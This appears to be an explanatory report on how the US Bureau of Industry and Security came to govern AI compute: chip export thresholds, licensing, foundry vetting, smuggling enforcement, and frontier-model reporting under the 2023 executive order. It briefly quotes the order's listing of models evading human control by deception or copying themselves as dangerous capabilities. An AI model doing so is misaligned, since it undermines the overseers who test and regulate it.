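# The Bureau of Industry and Security as the Home of US Compute Governance

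## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It writes the control rules, issues export licenses and investigates violations. Since October 2022 it has also set the conditions on which much of the world may buy the chips that train and run the largest AI models, and in 2024 it collected reports from American companies on the training of such models. No statute had made it a regulator of AI. Lawmakers, chipmakers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how an export-control agency came to hold the main US powers over AI computing, and about whether that was a good choice.

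Compute governance means steering the development or use of AI through the chips and data centers that supply its computing power, or "compute", by means such as reporting duties, licenses and limits on access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for this approach on physical and commercial grounds. Training a frontier model, one at the limit of current ability, often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and pass it on. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government that can impose rules on those firms can influence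 which AI systems get built, when and by whom.

BIS said its October 2022 chip rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage", a narrower aim than overseeing AI development. Both aims depend on knowing where the chips are, but BIS learns this through export licensing only for chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. A US company that buys ten thousand processors and installs them in Texas needs no export license, so BIS learns nothing from the licensing system about the models the company trains on them.

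### The bureau and its offices

An under secretary of commerce, currently Jeffrey Kessler, heads the bureau. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit requested by the Senate minority leader, reports that the bureau has fewer than 600 funded positions and that Commerce added a third line of work in fiscal 2022 to the historical two, Export Administration and Export Enforcement.

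Export Administration, the licensing side of BIS, reviews applications, writes the regulations and works with other governments on common controls. Its offices reflect a history of controlling weapons technology. One manages controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, and another covers the international groups that restrict nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. BIS says the Office of Technology Evaluation, also in Export Administration, analyzes whether export controls work and whether foreign buyers could get the same technology elsewhere.

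Export Enforcement employs special agents, sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods on their way out of the country. Analysts in the same branch review public and classified information about buyers and pass their findings to licensing officers. In *Enforcement leadership*, a 2024 page, BIS presents this closeness as a strength, saying that investigators and analysts "work closely together with licensing officers within a single bureau". The arrangement is clearly useful for chips, since the people who approve a sale work in the same organization as the people who find out where the goods went.

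The bureau's newest branch, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, deals with technology coming into the United States from foreign adversaries. In January 2025, for example, BIS prohibited certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles and their parts with close enough ties to China or Russia. GAO treats this work as separate from the bureau's traditional mission. BIS also investigates whether imports, including semiconductors, threaten national security. Its work therefore already extended some way beyond exports when the White House looked for an agency to collect information about AI.

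All of these offices must both protect national security and support American trade. The long title of the Export Administration Act of 1979, an earlier basis for the controls, included the aim "to minimize interference with the ability to engage in commerce". When BIS (2026) announced new limits on foreign use of AI chips, it committed the United States both to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from being used against the country.

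Critics think BIS has struck the wrong balance between commerce and national security for years. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, charged in a report that BIS "too often makes business and commerce the priority over national security", according to *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. His evidence included that nearly 98 percent of the controlled items exported to China in 2020 went without a license. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an item on the control list may not need a license for a particular country. There is also a security argument for considering commerce, because a control that costs American firms sales doesn't protect anyone if the buyer gets an equivalent product elsewhere.

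### How a license application moves through the system

Suppose that in December 2026 an American manufacturer wants to sell racks of AI servers to a data center company in Malaysia. Its lawyers start with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rulebook that sets out which items need a license for which destinations, users and uses.

The rules begin by classifying items. The Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gives each type of item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A chip's code depends mainly on measures of its computing power. Ordinary office computers would fall under other codes, with much lighter requirements.

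The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and a server that needs a license for one group may not need one for another. Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, and the chip rules usually treat Macau the same way. Malaysia is outside that group, but in November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. WilmerHale's client note on the new rule, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes an exemption for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Malaysian buyer has no American parent, so the manufacturer needs a license.

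The lawyers must still examine the end user, the organization that will receive the goods. They check its name against the government's screening lists and ask who owns it. The chip rules treat a Malaysian company with a Chinese ultimate parent much like a company in China.

Finally, the license requirement can depend on the end use. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license, whatever the destination country, if it knows that the hardware will go into a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS sets that amount in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. Willful ignorance does not excuse the exporter. According to WilmerHale, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if the data center will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance.

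The manufacturer then files its application through BIS's online system. Licensing officers screen the parties against internal watch lists and can ask for a pre-license check, in which officials verify that the buyer is reliable and the deal legitimate. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application but can waive review of certain types. Each independently recommends approving the license, denying it or returning the application without action. If the agencies disagree, the Operating Committee, a body within Export Administration, tries to resolve the case under a dispute procedure dating from a 1995 executive order. BIS then records the final decision. An approval can carry conditions, such as limits on who may use the servers, and BIS can send officials after delivery to verify that the machines are where they should be.

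On paper the process is fairly quick. It has a 90-day limit, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies doing business in China. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent of them. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites these figures from the agency's last published annual report.

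The EAR contain license exceptions, which let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license if the sale meets listed conditions. One exception covers certain less powerful chips not intended for data centers. The seller notifies BIS of a planned sale to China, waits 25 days, and can ship if BIS agrees. BIS can also add requirements by informing an individual company that it needs a license for specified items and customers.

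### Where the power comes from and how far it extends

BIS draws its permanent authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defense authorization act. Congress had repeatedly let ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapse, and presidents had kept the controls in force under emergency powers. ECRA authorizes BIS to keep a list of controlled items and to require licenses for exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also lets BIS take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law forbids it.

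The statute also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before acting. In April 2026, BIS postponed a deadline for chip designers by about eight months without prior notice. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) cites this exemption. Most of the major chip rules have been interim final rules, which take effect while the public is still sending in comments. BIS can therefore close a loophole within weeks of finding it, but the affected companies may learn the details only when the rule already binds them.

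ECRA is written in terms of items, a limit that has grown more important as AI companies rent computing power instead of buying machines. BIS used to advise that a firm supplying only computational capacity fell outside the EAR because it shipped nothing to its customer. The November 2026 rule makes some of that business subject to licensing, and WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly supports every part of the rule.

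The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled US items without a license. An interagency End-User Review Committee adds those it reasonably believes are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. For most of its history the list applied only to the organizations it named, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying controlled items. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which covers any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027, the date to which Washington and Beijing extended their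 trade truce.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without it, most AI chips would fall outside BIS's control, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. For example, a Taiwanese plant might use American tools to make a chip and ship it to the Singapore branch of a Beijing company. The chip never enters the United States, but since late 2023 the shipper has needed a BIS license if the chip is powerful enough, because the customer's headquarters are in China, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The October 2022 rules also restricted what American citizens and companies may do for certain Chinese chip projects anywhere in the world, even where no US-controlled item is involved, according to Mondaq's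 *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

A license requirement obliges the exporter to apply for permission, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that the EAR set for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under a presumption of approval, they approve it unless they find a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default, and reviewers weigh the particular buyer, item and use. In October 2023 BIS applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for China and a presumption of approval to most applications for places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, unless the customer had its headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country.

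These policies can change while the list of controlled chips stays the same. According to a law firm's commentary, *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (Mondaq, 2024), BIS moved certain license applications for chips going to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in March 2024, but kept the presumption of denial for supercomputer and chipmaking end uses. A company can therefore face the same license requirement two years in a row but have very different chances of getting a license.

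The agency's role in AI policy developed over eight years. Congress passed ECRA in August 2018, and BIS issued its first broad chip rules in October 2022. In October 2023, BIS tightened those rules, and President Biden signed an executive order directing Commerce to collect reports on frontier training. BIS added more foreign direct product rules in December 2024 and issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide license scheme for AI chips, in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it never enforced. It formally did so on November 19, 2026, in the interim final rule that required licenses for some remote access to advanced chips.

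## What the agency learned from the chip rules

BIS began its AI chip controls in late August 2022 with letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI processors, limiting some of their exports (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). About six weeks later it issued general rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS officials have since learned a good deal about AI hardware by writing, revising and enforcing those rules. Some of that knowledge would help an agency that oversees AI training, though some is useful only for controlling trade.

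### The rules of October 7, 2022

BIS created the classification 3A090 for processors that had computing power of at least 4,800, on the scale explained below, and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory. Connection speed matters because chips in a training run must keep passing results to one another, so a fast chip with slow links is much less useful in a large cluster. Exporters needed a license to send these chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

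A Chinese buyer could still try to build a large machine out of weaker chips, so BIS added an end-use control on supercomputers. Suppliers needed a license for many less powerful chips and computers if they knew the goods would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That space holds about 400 server racks. By Nvidia's published figures, roughly 3,000 of its H100 chips would reach the threshold. The definition suits machines that simulate weapons and weather better than it suits AI clusters, because AI developers mostly train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

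China could also make the chips itself. BIS therefore required a license for any item under its jurisdiction, even a spare part, if the exporter knew that it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory above a certain technical level. The threshold was the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer for logic chips, which do the computing, 128 layers for NAND flash memory, and an 18-nanometer half-pitch for DRAM memory. Exporters who did not know a factory's level still needed a license for chipmaking equipment, materials and related software. BIS presumed denial here too, but it promised case-by-case review for advanced factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

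To reach goods made abroad, BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips going to China and one for parts going into Chinese supercomputers. It also widened an existing rule to cover 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

The last part of the rules covered the work of Americans, which ECRA lets BIS control anywhere in the world when it supports certain weapons programs or foreign military intelligence services. BIS reasoned that China's policy of combining civilian and military industry makes it hard for an American to know whether a chip factory serves a weapons program. It then told the public that helping advanced Chinese chip factories could count as such support and required a license. An American engineer therefore needed a license to repair a Japanese machine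 in one of these factories, even if the EAR did not otherwise cover the machine.

### Working out a chip's score

BIS later gave the scale its current name, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the computation in training a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with.

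Nvidia rates the main version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its score is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. With 32-bit numbers it performs about 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of around 2,100. BIS uses the highest score a chip reaches in any format.

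Nvidia also advertises a figure for the H100 that is twice as high, because the chip can skip some multiplications by zero through a technique called sparsity. BIS ignores that gain. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* describes the score as listed processing power times the length of the operation, without sparsity. It also reports that Commerce officials gave companies a simple chart showing whether they could ship a processor.

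The H100 scores more than three times the 2022 threshold, and its links are well above 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, Nvidia's previous generation, scores 4,992 and has links of 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set both thresholds to catch it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the current TPP thresholds. That ratio fits a lower threshold of 1,600, which BIS introduced in October 2023 for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

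The measure is practical to enforce because BIS uses the highest figure that a manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. An exporter, a customs officer and a licensing officer should all get the same number without testing anything. But this makes BIS depend on the designer's honesty, which became a serious problem when the designer was working for a banned customer.

### Engineers, advisers and moving thresholds

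Much of the early thinking behind the rules came from outside the bureau. Before 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mapped the chip supply chain and argued for tighter controls on it. Two of the center's former staff, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, went on to handle technology policy at the White House's National Security Council. Their knowledge helped the government write a detailed rule, but BIS could not count on keeping that knowledge, because White House staff usually leave with the president they serve.

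BIS also relied on its technical advisory committees, groups of company experts who comment on proposed controls, and consulted them before issuing the October 2022 rules. Companies still complained that it had moved too fast. One commenter said that, judging by conversations shortly after publication, BIS staff did not seem ready to explain the rules. In its reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that it had trained the staff who answer public questions, published guidance and worked extensively with the committees on new limits for 3A090. It also defended its speed, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

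BIS replied to 43 sets of comments on 78 topics and changed the rule because of some of them. It had originally controlled any item on its list that met the performance limits of 3A090, leaving exporters to work out which products qualified. After companies objected, it named the nine classifications that contained such items and gave the controlled items in each a distinct label. It also replaced the interconnect test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area, after finding that uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

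BIS had a harder time with memory chips. In December 2024 it replaced the 18-nanometer limit for DRAM with limits on the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimeter. It took the numbers, 0.0019 square micrometers and 0.288 gigabits, from an industry roadmap. About six weeks later, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS admitted that the roadmap described a theoretical model. Real chips of that generation had larger cells and stored less per square millimeter, so some had escaped the definition. BIS changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometers and 0.20 gigabits to cover those chips, and added a test for the vertical connections that manufacturers use to stack memory chips.

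The episode reflects both badly and well on the agency's skill. BIS staff wrote the roadmap into law without checking it against actual products, but they found the error themselves within weeks and fixed it publicly. The following month, BIS had to correct the text of 3A090 in the same rule. Few regulators revise technical definitions this quickly.

The December 2024 rule also reflected a better understanding of what makes an AI chip useful. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM beside an AI processor that supply it with data. A processor with a very high TPP can still sit idle if data reaches it too slowly. BIS also controlled more chipmaking equipment and wrote new foreign direct product rules to keep such equipment from factories it named on the Entity List. In January 2025 it extended those rules to any facility producing advanced logic or DRAM for a country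 of concern, whether or not the facility was on the list.

By January 2026 the agency was using both computing power and memory speed to relax a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved export applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter met other conditions. It gave the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. BIS staff could evidently measure chips closely enough to admit particular products, but those measurements are not a reason for China to have them.

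### What BIS can see

Licensing gives BIS a steady supply of information about the chip trade. Each application identifies the buyer, the goods and the intended use, and BIS can keep that record whether or not it approves the sale. In October 2022, BIS expected the new controls to bring in about 1,700 more applications a year, about 1,600 of them for advanced chips and related items. The notification exception it created in October 2023 gives it similar details for some less powerful chips.

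BIS also improved the records of completed sales. Exporters file shipping data electronically with the government, but the filings used to show only an item's broad classification, so officials could not tell a controlled AI server from an ordinary one in the same category. In October 2023 BIS told exporters to begin the description of controlled items with the new label and to print the classification on the commercial invoice. According to BIS, the invoices also help foreign companies, which may not otherwise realize that US rules still apply when they resell the goods.

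End-use checks, in which officials visit to verify a delivery, depend on the host government's cooperation. On the morning it announced the chip rules, BIS also changed the rules for its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy it has been unable to confirm. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) explains that BIS could now move a company from that list to the much harsher Entity List if the company's government persistently failed to cooperate with checks. This gave BIS some leverage over governments that kept its inspectors out, but it meant punishing companies for something they may not control.

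Huawei, the Chinese technology group on the Entity List, exposed a gap in these controls. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, examined a Huawei AI processor and found a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, and it apparently had not known where these would end up.

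In January 2025, BIS explained, without naming Huawei, why foundries find it difficult to tell whether a chip exceeds the export limits. A foundry can have trouble judging a chip's performance from its design file, and its contract may forbid it from analyzing the file. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits. A customer could also order dies that looked harmless and have another company package them together into a more powerful product.

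BIS responded by shifting the burden of proof. It told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer was a controlled data center chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is one that BIS has approved or authorized.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
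- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the same thing.

The transistor limit rises in 2027 and again in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory. Foundries estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors their process can fit in a square millimeter. At 90 million per square millimeter, for example, a 400-square-millimeter die counts as having 36 billion transistors. Transistor count is a weaker measure of AI performance than TPP, but a foundry knows its own process and the size of the die it has made, so a customer cannot easily lie to it about either.

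BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries could count as "authorized" if they had no parent in an embargoed country and agreed to give information to the foundry. Every three months, the foundry would send BIS a completed vetting form for each authorized designer and report which chips it had sold them and how many. The foundry uses the form to record warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Authorized status was supposed to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS postponed that deadline.

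The design is clever because very few companies can manufacture these chips, so BIS can ask a handful of foundries about hundreds of customers instead of supervising each one. Foundries do not have to file quarterly reports for approved designers, though, so the reports cover smaller and less familiar firms and leave out the companies that design most of the chips used for AI. That exemption makes sense for catching front companies but would make little sense for counting the world's AI computing power.

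### What the enforcement cases taught

BIS has settled export cases with the hard drive maker Seagate, the chip-design software company Cadence, the chipmaking equipment maker Applied Materials, and the German engineering group Bosch. These companies had compliance departments and lawyers, so the cases were more about what the firms knew and how they interpreted the rules than about secret shipments.

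The Seagate case, which ended in April 2023 with a $300 million penalty, tested the foreign direct product rule. BIS found that Seagate had sold Huawei millions of hard drives in 2020 and 2021 without a license. Seagate made the drives abroad, but BIS held that its rules covered them because some of the factory equipment was itself a product of controlled American technology. BIS also pointed out that Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Both arguments are useful for chips, since BIS claims authority over Taiwanese processors on much the same ground and can ask why one supplier kept selling when the others had stopped.

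Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over its Chinese subsidiary's sales of design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which prosecutors said was China's National University of Defense Technology under another name. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because BIS believed that its supercomputers served nuclear weapons work. According to the Justice Department, an employee told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. By October 2022, the university's Entity List entry included Central South CAD Center and its initials as aliases. Screening software would catch that customer today, but it would not catch a new alias until someone reported it or an investigator found it.

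In February 2026, Applied Materials settled BIS charges that it had sent ion implantation machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and that the machines had then gone to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, without the licenses required because SMIC was on the Entity List. From the outside, the sale looked like an ordinary Korean export, so investigators had to follow the equipment through the company's own supply chain.

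The smuggling prosecutions involve smaller and stranger businesses. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors. Prosecutors said members of the wider network removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and replaced them with labels from a nonexistent company. In a Florida case, prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly through a firm registered as a real estate business. Investigators in cases like these look for payments from unexplained foreign accounts, false descriptions on shipping papers and buyers with no obvious reason to own a data center.

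A New York indictment in March 2026 raised doubts about inspections. Prosecutors alleged that three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, which was not charged, had helped divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They said the group had set out dummy servers to satisfy auditors after the real ones were gone. If the allegation is true, inspectors can't confirm that the real servers are still there just by counting. It would be harder to deceive inspectors who checked serial numbers and switched the machines on.

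### From chips to training runs

BIS's skill with thresholds would carry over fairly well to AI training, because the arithmetic is closely related. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for thirty days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. Developers rarely get close to full speed, and at 40 percent the total would be about 10²⁵. An official who knows how many chips a company has, and how they are connected, can estimate the largest model it could train in a given time and reject implausible reports, such as a huge training run by a company without the machines for it.

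BIS staff would also know that the effect of a limit on the plain number of operations depends partly on the number format. The ten thousand chips can perform twice as many operations if the developer uses 8-bit numbers. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying by the bit length. Staff who have already dealt with it for chips should find it easier to write a sensible limit for training.

BIS cannot tell from any of this which model a company is training. A company could use the same ten thousand chips for a month to train one large model or twenty small ones, run a finished chatbot for customers, or forecast the weather, and the export records, if there were any, would look identical. The number of operations doesn't settle how capable or dangerous a model is either, because that also depends on the data, the methods and the training that follows the main run. Judging it requires people who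 can test models. Officials can look up a chip's published specification, but developers often discover what a new model can do only by testing it after training.

The foundry system is the part of the data work that would transfer best. BIS learned to get information about many customers from a few suppliers that already deal with them. Cloud companies are in a similar position because they rent computing power to developers who own no chips. A cloud company can verify a customer's identity, ask who owns the customer, and report unusually large orders. It knows much less about what the computing is for, because the customer's work is confidential and a technical file may not reveal what it will become. BIS had the same problem with foundries. It was able to exempt Nvidia from foundry reports because Nvidia was unlikely to be a front for Huawei, but it would have to include the biggest AI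 developers to learn about frontier training.

BIS's enforcement experience would help it catch false reports. Agents who have compared invoices, emails and shipping papers can check a company's statement about its computing power against its chip purchases and electricity bills. But the export cases all concerned goods or technology that had gone to the wrong customer, which investigators could prove without knowing what anybody had computed. When a company trains a dangerous model in its own American data center, there is no such shipment to trace, and BIS would have to ask the company about the training.

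## Frontier-AI reporting under the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 reached private companies. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require AI developers and the owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government. Neither group had to get permission, so a company that filed its reports could train any model it chose.

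The developers' duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

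Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report on:

- training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

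The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Cluster owners had to report only the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. Export licensing could not give BIS this information about chips that stayed in the country.

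### The thresholds in chips and days

The order set its reporting thresholds in computing power because companies had to report their plans before there was a model to test. It told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Until Commerce set its own, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. They also applied to any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

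Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take a cluster of about 101,000 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At Nvidia's rating of 700 watts per chip, they would draw about 71 megawatts before cooling. At peak speed, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, it would need about 29 days.

Morrison Foerster's client note *The AI Executive Order* puts the reporting threshold at only around 50,000 H100s. That estimate uses Nvidia's higher advertised performance figure, which includes the gain from sparsity. Unlike the chip rules, the order did not specify whether to count that gain, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could not be sure whether it had to report. The order also counted operations without TPP's adjustment for bit length, so it was unclear which number format to use.

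The two main thresholds partly covered each other's gaps. Ten thousand H100s are about a tenth of a reportable cluster, so their owner would not have to report them. But a single training run on all of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in 117 days at peak speed, or nearly ten months at 40 percent, and the company would then have to report on the model.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A thousand H100s could cross it in 28 hours at peak speed, so it could apply to a university laboratory or a small drug company. Morrison Foerster suggests that any model above either threshold must count as a dual-use foundation model, but the biological threshold fits poorly with the order's definition of that term. A model trained on protein sequences has not learned from broad data and may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires.

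Morrison Foerster cites a *Time* report in which someone present at a briefing said a Biden official had explained that the general threshold was set so that current models would fall below it but the next generation probably would not. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold.

### The survey of January 2024

The order assigned the reports to the Commerce Department, and they went to BIS mainly because it already had the legal power to demand them under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the DPA in 1950, after the Korean War began, to help the president direct industry toward defense needs. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report.

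Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when this helps administer the act. This authority expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated it to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. BIS has long used it to survey industries for the armed services, NASA and other agencies, usually asking about topics such as employees, suppliers, finances and production.

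The power does not depend on an export, so it applies even to a model that never leaves its developer's servers. A person who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would not deter a large AI company, but the prison term would presumably deter its executives.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory AI survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. This approach relied on BIS already knowing whom to ask, which was not very difficult in early 2024, when few companies could afford to develop such a model.

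Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That goal went further than the reporting provisions, which required companies to hand over test results but not to run tests or withhold a model that failed. Boak also reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

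By late October 2024 the companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the clusters they had that could train them, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The department gave no names or numbers. The DPA forbids publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful the answers were. Still, the survey shows that BIS could get private safety information from AI developers within months, without a new statute.

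### The proposal for quarterly reports

A single survey goes out of date quickly because companies are constantly building clusters and training models. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports regular. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the earlier questionnaire a "pilot survey". The proposal would require companies to come forward without BIS having to find them first.

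Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), an American company planning to begin a training run above the threshold in August would have had to email BIS by April 15, listing everything above the thresholds that it planned to do before October 15. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions covering at least the topics in the executive order, with 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and another seven days to reply to any request for clarification.

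Further notices would have been due each July, October, January and April. For seven quarters after filing a report, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that each quarter. This would have given BIS a record of companies that stopped and later resumed large training runs.

The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American company training in Norway would have had to report, but a French company training in France would not.

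BIS kept the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the definition of a cluster:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Gain from skipping zeros (sparsity) | Order silent | Excluded |
| Network links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
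| Location | One data center | No such condition |

The change on sparsity settled the dispute between 50,000 and 101,000 chips in favor of 101,000, at least for 16-bit operations. BIS also stated that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as it does when BIS scores chips. These details suggest that BIS staff applied what they had learned from the chip rules, although they did not adopt the adjustment for bit length that would have removed the remaining ambiguity.

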